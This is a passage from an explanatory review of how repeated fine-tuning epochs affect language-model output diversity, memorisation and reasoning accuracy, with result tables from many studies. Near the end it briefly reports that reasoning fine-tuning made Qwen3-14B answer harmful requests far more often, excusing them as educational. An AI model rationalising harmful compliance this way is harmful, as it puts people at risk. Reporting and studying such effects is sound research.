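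Other researchers have trained different kinds of model from scratch on 5% samples of the same Korean data. Kim and Bansal tested a Bayesian network, a GAN and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct it. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into records step by step. None of these models had any pretraining on text:

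| Model trained from scratch | Recall | Precision | Error on pairs of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 78.4% | 73.7% | 0.084 |
| Variational autoencoder | 81.0% | 71.8% | 0.127 |
| GAN | 80.2% | 79.7% | 0.064 |
| GAN with a penalty for unfamiliar records | 74.7% | 89.0% | 0.094 |
| Diffusion model | 83.8% | 81.1% | 0.034 |

All but the penalised GAN had higher recall than the ordered language model, and the diffusion model had higher recall than either language model. The diffusion model also trained for 700 epochs without copying its sample, perhaps because each pass adds fresh noise to the records, so the model never sees exactly the same input twice. Training a generator for many epochs therefore does not always cause the loss of variety that Lim and colleagues observed.

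The penalised GAN traded recall for precision using only similarity to the training data, without pretrained knowledge. Kim and Bansal found that sampling zeros tend to lie closer to the nearest training record than structural zeros do, so they penalised the generator for producing records far from the sample. This raised precision by 9.3 points and lowered recall by 5.5, a trade-off much like the one that comes with more epochs.

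Even so, the random-order language model had higher recall and precision than the penalised GAN. This is the best evidence in these results that pretraining helped, but the models also differ in architecture and in how they represent a record.

If the variety came from knowledge of the world, larger models should have higher recall because they have more of that knowledge. Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of GPT-2 of 355 million and 774 million parameters. Recall was 75.0% and 76.2%, compared with 76.7% for the small model in the same test. The paper's text reports a slight increase, but its table shows a slight decrease. The differences are about as large as the one between the small model's two reported results, 76.0% and 76.7%. Lim and colleagues conclude that a small model already captures the relationships that matter, but it could also have learned those relationships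 mostly from the survey. All three models trained for the same number of epochs, so faster memorisation in the larger ones could also have hidden an advantage from their extra knowledge.

The experiment by Zhao, Birke and Chen (2023) in *TabuLa* comes closest to the missing control. They trained the same reduced GPT-2 on six tables, including census, loan and house-price data, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The randomly initialised model reproduced the correlations between columns better on every table. Zhao and colleagues suggest that table rows are too unlike GPT-2's pretraining text for the pretrained weights to help.

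This test doesn't settle the question for the survey model, because it didn't measure sampling zeros. Zhao and colleagues also shortened column names and categories to single tokens, sometimes using arbitrary abbreviations, and removed the word "is" between them. A pretrained model cannot use what it has learned about the word "retired" if the table contains only a code for it. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Great on Tabular Prediction* (2024) reports that weights pretrained on text seem to work better than random ones when the task is to predict one column rather than generate whole rows.

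Pretraining on similar data helps more clearly. In *TabuLa*, models first trained on a table of network traffic did better on the other tables, whether they originally started from pretrained or random weights. In *Generating Focussed Molecule Libraries for Drug Discovery with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), a model trained on a large collection of molecules before fine-tuning did much better than one trained only on the small target set.

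### Novelty and validity in molecules and proteins

Chemists face a similar trade-off when they fine-tune language models to propose new molecules, which they write as strings of text. They usually measure validity and novelty. *Structural optimization of drug molecules with incrementally trained language models* defines validity as the share of generated strings that a chemistry program can read as molecules. Novelty is the share of the distinct molecules that are not in the training set. Both are easier to compute than precision and recall because they do not require a list of every real molecule, but they are less informative, since a valid molecule may be impossible to make and a novel one may be useless.

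In *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design*, the share of valid molecules dropped early in fine-tuning and then gradually rose. It was 96% before fine-tuning and between 75% and 87% afterwards, depending on the dataset, and the paper suggests that longer fine-tuning might have raised it further. The share of distinct molecules also fell, because the fine-tuned model covered a narrower range of chemistry.

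The survey model's precision rose with more epochs instead, probably because it started from a different point. The molecule generator had already learned to write valid molecules in pretraining, so the first updates could disturb that ability. GPT-2 had to learn the survey format from scratch, so its early epochs could only help. Novelty can also be high before any fine-tuning. In *Generative Chemical Language Models for Energetic Materials Discovery* (2026), about 99% of the molecules that the pretrained models generated were not in their training data.

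In *TRILL*, researchers fine-tuned one model on proteins that block the bacterial defence system CRISPR and another on short proteins that can enter cells, for ten epochs each. After every epoch, they generated 5,000 proteins from each model and used separate classifiers to predict how many were of the intended type. The share was highest after the first epoch, at 95% and 90% respectively. It then dropped and eventually returned almost to its first value, varying by about 40% over the ten epochs. The paper warns that the later successes may differ from the early ones, because a model trained for too long may repeat parts of its training proteins.

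Some copying can be useful, though. *Scaffold Hopping with Generative Reinforcement Learning* describes a search for new molecules that resemble a known one. The researchers fine-tuned their generator on the known molecule for 20 epochs, sampled 10,000 strings after each epoch, and picked a version that had more than a 5% chance of reproducing that molecule. They then trained that version further.

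Novelty can also fall for reasons other than memorisation. *G2T-LLM* (2024) fine-tuned a language model for ten epochs on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 small molecules. Validity stayed near 98.5%, but novelty fell from 90.4% with the smallest training set to 86.5% with the middle one and 73.9% with the largest. Over the same range, the generated molecules matched the real distribution more closely. The largest run took ten times as many updates as the smallest, which may have increased copying. But a larger training set also contains more of the molecules that a good generator ought to produce, especially when the collection only includes molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms.

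The best value for novelty is therefore usually below 100%. In the Korean survey, about 54% of the people outside the training sample share a combination with someone in it. A perfect generator would reproduce those combinations just as often, so fewer than half of its records would be new.

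## Does fine-tuning always narrow the range of outputs?

Fine-tuning can narrow or widen a model's range of outputs, depending on how varied the model already was and how varied the target is. More passes over a small dataset tend to make a model more confident, whether or not it is right, while more data from a population brings the model's variety closer to the population's.

### More epochs, fewer problems solved

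The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and tested it on 500 others. They trained the model to give the final answer without any working.

They measured pass@N, the share of problems solved by at least one of N sampled answers. If there are M problems, and p_i is the model's chance of solving problem i with a single sample, the expected value is

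$$\text{pass@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^N\Big]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A larger N is useful when a program can check the answers, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for mathematics. The results were:

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
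| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Every epoch raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in one try, and lowered pass@256, the share solved within 256 tries. A developer who measured only pass@1 would have kept the fourth checkpoint, which solved about a third fewer problems than the first when given 256 tries. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

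This cannot happen on a single problem, because raising p_i raises the chance of success for every N. It can happen across several problems if training makes the model better at some and worse at others. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Further training raises its success rate to 90% on three of them and lowers it to 0.1% on the other seven:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
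|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| After | 27% | 31% | 46% |

With 256 tries, the first model almost always solves all ten problems. The second reliably solves three and has about a 23% chance of solving each of the others.

The MATH results show a similar shift. If every test problem had had the same 4.4% chance of success after the first epoch, pass@16 would have been 51%. It was 30%, so the model's ability was already uneven across problems. After the fourth epoch, equal chances would have given 71%, but pass@16 was only 23%.

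Some of the lost coverage probably came from lucky guesses. Many MATH answers are short numbers, and a program that picks random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a 98% chance of hitting any given answer in that range within 4,000 tries. Pass@N counts both lucky guesses and a partial ability to solve the problem, but losing the guesses matters less.

### Overconfidence and a loss that limits it

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. They found that the probability the model gave to its greedy-decoded answer rose over the four epochs, but by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct. Drawing more samples from such a model mostly returns the same wrong answer.

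How confident a model should be depends on how many tries it gets. Suppose its first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice the other 40%. With one try, it should always give its first choice. With two independent tries, always giving the first choice still succeeds only 60% of the time, but giving the first choice with 60% probability and the second with 40% on each try succeeds 76% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove bounds on the best level of confidence for models whose more confident answers are more often right, and both bounds fall as the number of tries grows.

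Pass@256 could fall even without repetition. Late in the first epoch, the researchers tested the effect of a further update on problems the model had not yet seen. The easiest problems would have lowered pass@256, although problems at every difficulty level had raised it earlier in the epoch. Once a model can answer easy questions, further training on them mainly makes it more certain of its answers.

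Their remedy replaces the usual loss with one based on N tries:

$$\ell_N(x,y) = -\ln\Big(1-\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)^N\Big)$$

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability of the whole correct answer, not of one token. For N = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger N, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N\,(1-p)^{N-1}\,p}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

where p is short for p_θ(y|x). At N = 256, the factor F is 0.88 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%, 0.21 at 1% and 0.03 at 2%. Training therefore almost stops pushing an answer up once 256 samples would probably include it, and the remaining updates go mainly to problems the model still finds hard. The best choice of N for training was close to the number of tries allowed in the test. Models trained for many tries did worse when they had only a few.

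Narrowing was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning. With the ordinary loss, pass@64 was 51.2% after one epoch, 61.7% after three and 60.9% after five, and the small final drop is within sampling error. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% over the same epochs. After five epochs, an approximate version of the modified loss gave a higher pass@64 than the ordinary loss (64.3%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8%). The severe narrowing in the table above may therefore be specific to training on answers alone, which gives the model no reasoning steps to vary.

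Chen and colleagues also adapted the loss to theorem proving, where it limits the model's confidence in each step of a proof. Five models trained with different limits, including one with the ordinary loss, together proved 62.2% of the test theorems from a library for the proof checker Lean. The ordinary model proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. However, when each model had 4,000 attempts, none beat the ordinary one by as much as one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from combining the models, and the comparison did not include a combination of five ordinary models.

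### Measuring variety against a target

Pass@N rewards variety only if it leads to a correct answer. For a survey generator, the right amount of variety is whatever the population has. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt match. For a distribution π over possible outputs, it is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

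The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. It is 1 when the model's outputs are as varied as the target's, above 1 when they are less varied, and below 1 when they are more varied. For a collision probability C, 1/C is the number of equally common outputs that would give the same probability.

If 60% of villagers drive to work, 30% take the bus and 10% cycle, the collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, equivalent to about 2.2 equally common choices. A ratio of 1 does not mean that a model has the right distribution, because a model whose output had 60% of villagers cycling, 30% taking the bus and 10% driving would have the same collision probability.

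Skobelev and colleagues split the expected ratio into three terms. The average is over models fitted independently, each to its own random sample:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\,p\cdot b}_{\text{alignment}}\Big]$$

- Here p is the target distribution, q is a fitted model's distribution, and b is the bias, the average q minus p.
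- The variance term is the sum of the variances of the individual probabilities from one fit to another. It is never negative, so differences between samples always raise the expected ratio.
- The squared bias is also never negative.
- The alignment term is positive if the bias favours outputs that are already common in the target, and negative if it favours rare ones. Only this term can make the models too varied on average.

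Three simple models of the villagers show how the terms combine:

| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives each choice a third | 0 | 0.127 | −0.253 | 0.72 |
| Always gives 80%, 15% and 5% | 0 | 0.065 | +0.140 | 1.45 |
| Copies the frequencies in a random sample of ten villagers | 0.054 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |

The last model has no bias, but it is still too narrow on average, because any small sample overstates some choices and understates others.

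The paper also proves a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The KL divergence here is the model's expected loss on new examples from the population, minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. A model that predicts the population almost perfectly must therefore produce almost the right variety of outputs. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this, and the bound gets weaker if extra epochs lower the training loss but raise the loss on new examples.

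The bound also becomes useless for long outputs, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound has this problem in their experiment on computer programs.

### What happened with more data

Their first experiment used artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. They trained 100 small GPT models at each of 100 dataset sizes, in two settings. Models that started from random weights produced outputs that were too varied with the smallest datasets and too narrow with most larger ones.

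In the other setting, the researchers first trained each model to favour 32 common tokens, then fine-tuned it on between 500 and a million sequences. Before fine-tuning, the average collision ratio was 5.2, almost entirely from squared bias and alignment, because all the models favoured the same tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the ratio was still 4.5, but nearly all of the excess now came from variance, because each model's outputs were narrowed by its own sample instead of its prior. With more sequences, the ratio moved towards 1.

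The survey experiment is closer to practical use. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned two Gemma and two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options with how real people in that group answered.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The smaller Qwen model started close to 1, but fine-tuning on small datasets made it worse, raising its ratio to as much as 2.2 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. For the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples is only about eight answers per question,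 so the models must have applied much of what they learned about one group or question to others.

The comparison group included people whose answers were in the training data. Median collision ratios after training on all the data were between 1.03 and 1.08 when measured against respondents held out from both training and loss checks. The distributions also improved, which the collision ratio alone could not show. The typical share of probability on the wrong options fell from 32–76%, depending on the model and survey, to 6–11%.

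In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs almost never match exactly, so they measured how similar the programs were in structure. On the same problems, variety was closer to the human level (a ratio of 1) after training than before. Median ratios fell from 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.97 for both Gemma models, and rose from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00 for the Qwen models.

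The programming result is weaker evidence than the survey result. The measure covered only outputs that Python could parse. These made up 13.5% of one Qwen model's outputs before training and 89.7% after, so the before-and-after comparison used very different selections of programs. The researchers also compared the models' programs with accepted human solutions without requiring them to solve the problem.

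### More data or more passes?

Skobelev and colleagues varied the amount of data, while Chen and colleagues varied the number of passes over a fixed set. In the survey and programming experiments, every model trained for three epochs, whether it had eight examples or several million, so these experiments cannot show how training for ten or forty epochs affects the variety of outputs.

The decomposition gives some idea. If a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of n independent outputs for one prompt, its bias is zero and the expected ratio is

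$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{D-1}{n}$$

where D = 1/C(p) is the effective number of choices in the population. More passes over the same n examples bring a flexible model closer to this value. Only more examples bring the value itself closer to 1.

For a multiple-choice question with D = 2.2 and 1,000 answers, the ratio is 1.001, so even perfect copying would be almost undetectable. But for whole survey records, if the population is as varied as one made up of 10,000 equally common kinds of people, a model that copies 1,000 records will have a ratio of about 11. The good survey results are therefore encouraging for a developer who wants a distribution over a few options, but they are weak evidence about generating complete records from a small sample.

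The experiments with artificial languages come closest to testing repetition. In the setting with the 32 favoured tokens, every model received 4,000 updates regardless of how much data it had. If the batch size was also constant, models with 500 sequences were trained on each one 2,000 times as often as models with a million. The large variance at 500 sequences would be expected from many passes over a small sample, but the number of passes and the sample size changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

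The two papers' measures can give conflicting results for the same model. A MATH problem usually has one correct final answer, so the target's collision probability is 1. A model that spreads its guesses has a collision ratio below 1, and the ratio rises towards 1 as the model grows more confident, even if it is confident in the wrong answer. Extra epochs in Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore brought the model's variety closer to the target's as measured by this ratio, but did so by removing the uncertainty that had let the model find correct answers on later tries.

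Researchers have proposed losses that directly protect the variety of outputs, such as GEM and TOFU, but Skobelev and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can be enough to maintain it when there is plenty of representative data.

### Hyperfitting

Very long training on a small dataset can also make a model's text less repetitive. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting. They used a low learning rate of 1e-6 to preserve as much pretrained knowledge as possible.

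They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News and had them continue each text with greedy decoding. Ordinary pretrained models often repeat themselves when decoded this way. Before hyperfitting, the smallest model repeated one sentence about a man becoming a father until it reached the length limit.

Hired readers compared each continuation with the original human text. The table shows how often they preferred the model's version or judged it equally good. It also shows the type-token ratio, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, for the last 96 tokens of each continuation. The ratio for human text was 73.8%.

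| Model | Readers' approval before | After | Type-token ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 34.3% | 17.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 42.9% | 34.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 61.6% |

For the three smaller models, greedy decoding after hyperfitting also beat random sampling from the original models, which raised approval to only 21–39%.

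The models were not simply reciting their training passages. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training data, although the longest shared run was 40 tokens. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked the models from continuing any five-token sequence found in that data, approval hardly changed. TinyLlama's type-token ratio stayed above 50% even when it was trained on 16 passages for the same 5,000 updates, or about 2,500 epochs.

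Hyperfitting nevertheless narrowed the models' predictions. On the original texts, Llama 3.1 8B's average probability for its most likely token rose from 48% to 74%, and its perplexity rose from 13 to 103. The type-token ratio measures variety within one text, while the collision ratio measures variety between several outputs for one prompt. A model can avoid repetition within a story and still write the same story every time. Greedy decoding always produces the same output for a given prompt, and Carlsson and colleagues note that even random sampling from a hyperfitted model may be nearly deterministic.

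They also compared the generated texts with one another and found slightly less overlap after hyperfitting for two of the three models tested. But these texts continued different openings, so the comparison does not show how many different continuations a model would write for a single one. A survey generator needs varied continuations of the same opening because it starts every record with the same words.

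### How hyperfitting changes a model's choices

A low training loss requires a model to give nearly all its probability to one token. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesise that learning to do this also teaches the model to put good continuations at the top of its ranking, an effect they call top-rank encouragement. The tokens it ranks first depend partly on chance. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same passages in a different order, about 30% of its top choices changed, even when they swapped only two passages.

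In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main effect and tested whether it was equivalent to lowering the temperature. They trained on 2,000 samples for up to 260 epochs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the type-token ratio nearly doubled by epoch 20 and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140, so most of the extra training was unnecessary for raising it.

In the TinyLlama test, the original model's temperature was set to make its predictions as concentrated as those of the hyperfitted model. The original model's type-token ratio stayed at 0.40, compared with 0.68 after hyperfitting. The almost unchanged score suggests that both models used greedy decoding. If so, changing the temperature could not have affected the output, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. The token rankings are better evidence. In a sample of 256 steps, the hyperfitted model picked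 the original model's top token 61% of the time, one ranked second to tenth 26% of the time, and a lower-ranked one 13% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether hyperfitting makes certain tokens more likely in every context. They took the 500 tokens that had risen most in the ranking and added their average increase in logit, at various strengths, to the original model. This made its text more repetitive, so the effect of hyperfitting must depend on context.

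The effect was stronger in some models than in others. Li and colleagues report that the type-token ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.28 to 0.61 for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 0.32 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The Qwen model's rate of repeated token pairs barely changed in that test, although its type-token ratio reached 0.78 when they trained it on news instead.

TinyLlama changed most in its last layer, where internal representations spread over many more directions than before. Li and colleagues therefore tried training only the last five layers, using LoRA. This produced about a quarter of full hyperfitting's improvement in type-token ratio and about half of its reduction in repeated pairs. The last layers therefore account for some of the effect in this model, but not all of it.

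The hyperfitted models became more fluent but lost some pretrained knowledge. Carlsson and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt. Hyperfitting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.6% to 60.2% and DeepSeek 7B's from 49.4% to 48.4%.

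## When does training for many epochs help?

Training for many epochs helps most when a capable pretrained model is learning to write long worked reasoning and is scored only on its final answers. With shorter solutions, accuracy stops improving after a few epochs, while the model's output keeps getting less varied. Long training can also reduce what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which often follows fine-tuning.

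### Repetition against new data

The strongest evidence for many epochs comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Kopiczko and colleagues. They fine-tuned three base models (pretrained models with no instruction training) on long chains of thought, step-by-step solutions of up to 10,000 tokens written by another model. Each update used one example, so with the number of updates fixed at 51,200, a run could make one pass over 51,200 examples or 32 passes over 1,600.

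The researchers tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives average accuracy, and the last column shows how many of its training tokens Olmo3-7B ranked first:

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B's training-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
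| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one epoch on 51,200. The learning rate does not explain this gap, because the researchers chose the rate that worked best for the one-epoch run and used it for every other run. Olmo3-7B's pass@N, the share of problems it solved at least once in N attempts, also rose from 40% to 74%, whereas Chen and colleagues saw pass@N fall when they trained a model on answers without reasoning.

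Repeating examples can help more than adding new ones, but new examples can still help. In another experiment, Olmo3-7B trained for one epoch on 6,400 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B and averaged 10.6%. Three more epochs on the same examples raised the average to 24.1%, while one epoch on four times as many examples reached only 13.3%. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised the average from 26.1% to 35.5%. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the solutions, the same increase made almost no difference.

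Qwen3-4B did best at 8 epochs and declined with more. The extra passes may not be the only cause of the decline, because the training budget was fixed and runs with more epochs therefore used fewer examples. The 128-epoch run had only 400 examples, compared with 6,400 in the 8-epoch run.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

A model that never stops reasoning never gives an answer. Kopiczko and colleagues let each answer run to 30,000 tokens and found that single-epoch models finished only 24% of them, compared with 89% for 32-epoch models. For GPQA, their appendix separates finishing from being right:

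| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy is the finishing rate multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so the higher finishing rate accounts for the whole gain on GPQA. (The paper's main results give somewhat lower scores for the same three settings, from 11.5% to 34.0%, but the trend is the same.)

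This does not prove that the model's reasoning stayed the same. The single-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, because they need less working. The 16-epoch model was almost as accurate on nearly all the questions, including those the single-epoch model tended to leave unfinished, so it may well have reasoned better. Researchers could separate the two effects by making both models answer after a set number of tokens, or by comparing them only on questions that both finish.

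It is also unclear why repetition teaches a model to finish its answers. Each update used one complete example, so every run in the first table trained on 51,200 endings, counting repeats. The runs with less repetition therefore did not lack practice at ending an answer.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that accuracy in mathematics and code improved until about the fifth epoch and then levelled off. It suggests that some overfitting helps because of exposure bias. During training, a model always reads the correct preceding text, but when it generates an answer it has to continue from its own mistakes. A model that makes an unrecoverable mistake once in 10,000 tokens will get through a 10,000-token solution without one only 37% of the time. If more epochs make it confident enough to cut the rate to one in 100,000, it will succeed 90% of the time. For a 200-token solution, the same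 improvement only raises the success rate from 98% to 99.8%. This would explain why repetition matters so much for long reasoning, but it is still a hypothesis. One could test it by sampling from the single-epoch model at a lower temperature to see whether it finishes more often.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest instead that repetition brings out abilities the model already had. Their finding that the solutions did not need to be correct fits this idea. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs either on solutions with right final answers or on solutions with wrong ones. The wrong solutions gave slightly better scores on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%), and a slightly worse one on AIME 2025. The model must therefore have learned something other than the answers, such as how to organise and finish a long solution. They add that the wrong solutions may have come from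 harder problems, which could have made them more useful.

### Memorisation as a sign that the gains are over

In these experiments, accuracy stopped improving at about the time the model could predict nearly every training token. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore propose using training-token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs. It is easy to compute and reached nearly 100% after 16 epochs with either 200 or 3,200 examples.

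A model's score can start to fall before its training-token accuracy levels off. Qwen3-4B scored highest when its training-token accuracy was 96.1%, and its score had dropped 3.4 points by the time accuracy reached 99.9%.

Validation loss would have been a worse guide, because loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially with more epochs even though the model's test scores improved. Its predictions also became more concentrated. As with LIMA, the loss can rise because the model comes to favour other valid solutions.

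Repetition also caused less forgetting than new data did. The researchers compared many epochs on 200 examples with one epoch on larger datasets, matching the number of updates. Repetition lowered Olmo3-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by less than new data did. One likely reason is that the gradient shrinks as the model memorises its examples, so later updates barely change the weights, while new examples keep changing them. However, the researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests show less forgetting than tests that require written answers.

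### The dip and recovery

More epochs can also improve performance on subjects missing from the fine-tuning data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, questioned the common view that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. (Their first author, Qihan Ren, is not the author of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions that a program had checked. The table shows its average scores over three runs:

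| Epochs | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.25 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

All four scores fell sharply in the first quarter of an epoch, then recovered and eventually passed their starting values. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics and slightly better at code and science, but worse at following instructions. It was still undertrained at that point, though these results could be mistaken for poor generalisation. With a learning rate five times lower, the one-epoch model was also worse than the base model at code.

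Unfinished answers seem to explain part of this dip too. After a quarter of an epoch, the average answer on the instruction-following test had grown from 3,700 tokens to 28,300, close to the limit of 32,768, so most answers probably reached the limit. Early in training, the model imitated the length of the solutions but often repeated itself without making progress. Later, its answers became shorter and its scores recovered.

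Here too, repeating a small dataset worked better than training once on a larger one. Over 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight epochs on 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA, while one epoch on 20,000 problems gave 48.0% and 46.8%. Training for eight epochs on all 20,000 problems, with larger batches, raised the scores to 66.0% and 63.3%.

The recovery depended on good data. When Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with shorter human-written ones of mixed quality, the same model showed little or no recovery, and its code score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Removing the exploratory reasoning but keeping the final explanations avoided this damage but lost most of the mathematical gain. The model then scored 17.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0% after training on the full reasoning. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the AIME score to 41.7%,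 so the model was learning methods such as checking and backtracking as well as mathematics.

The strength of the base model also mattered. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models recovered but gained less than the larger one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended slightly worse at mathematics and code, and its code answers still averaged about 29,000 tokens after eight epochs. However, its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Granite-4.1-8B, although larger, did not recover fully. It improved greatly in mathematics and code, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and returned only to 42.3%.

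Safety got worse while reasoning improved. Qwen3-14B gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and to 53.7% afterwards. When it was fine-tuned on data without the long reasoning, the figure was 23.3%. After training on long reasoning, the model often produced justifications for answering, for example that a request was educational.

### Over-memorisation

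A model can stay accurate while getting worse in other ways. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe over-memorisation, a state in which a model has heavily memorised its training data and has high perplexity on held-out solutions, yet still answers test questions well. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10.

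Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, was 75.6% at epoch 3 and 76.4% at epoch 10. By epoch 10, perplexity on the test solutions had risen to about 4.5 times its value at epoch 3, and the average score on six other benchmarks had fallen from 60.2% to 58.1%.

About half of that fall came from one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy dropped from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so this score probably reflects the form of the model's answers more than its knowledge. Without this benchmark, the average fell from 68.6% to 67.4%.

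The model also became more sensitive to wording. Ruan and colleagues opened each GSM8K prompt with a harmless sentence, such as a remark about working through the problem together. Averaged over four such sentences, this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at epoch 3 and by 4.0 points at epoch 10.

The loss of variety was larger and more consistent. The researchers measured it in two ways. EAD counts distinct runs of one to five tokens, with a correction for the length of the text. The Sentence-BERT score is one minus the average similarity in meaning between answers, as judged by a separate network. Higher values mean more variety on both:

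| Model and method | EAD, normal | EAD, over-memorised | Sentence-BERT, normal | Sentence-BERT, over-memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 47.71 | 37.71 | 9.08 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 48.66 | 35.52 | 10.40 | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B, all weights | 54.20 | 37.39 | 15.50 | 8.39 |
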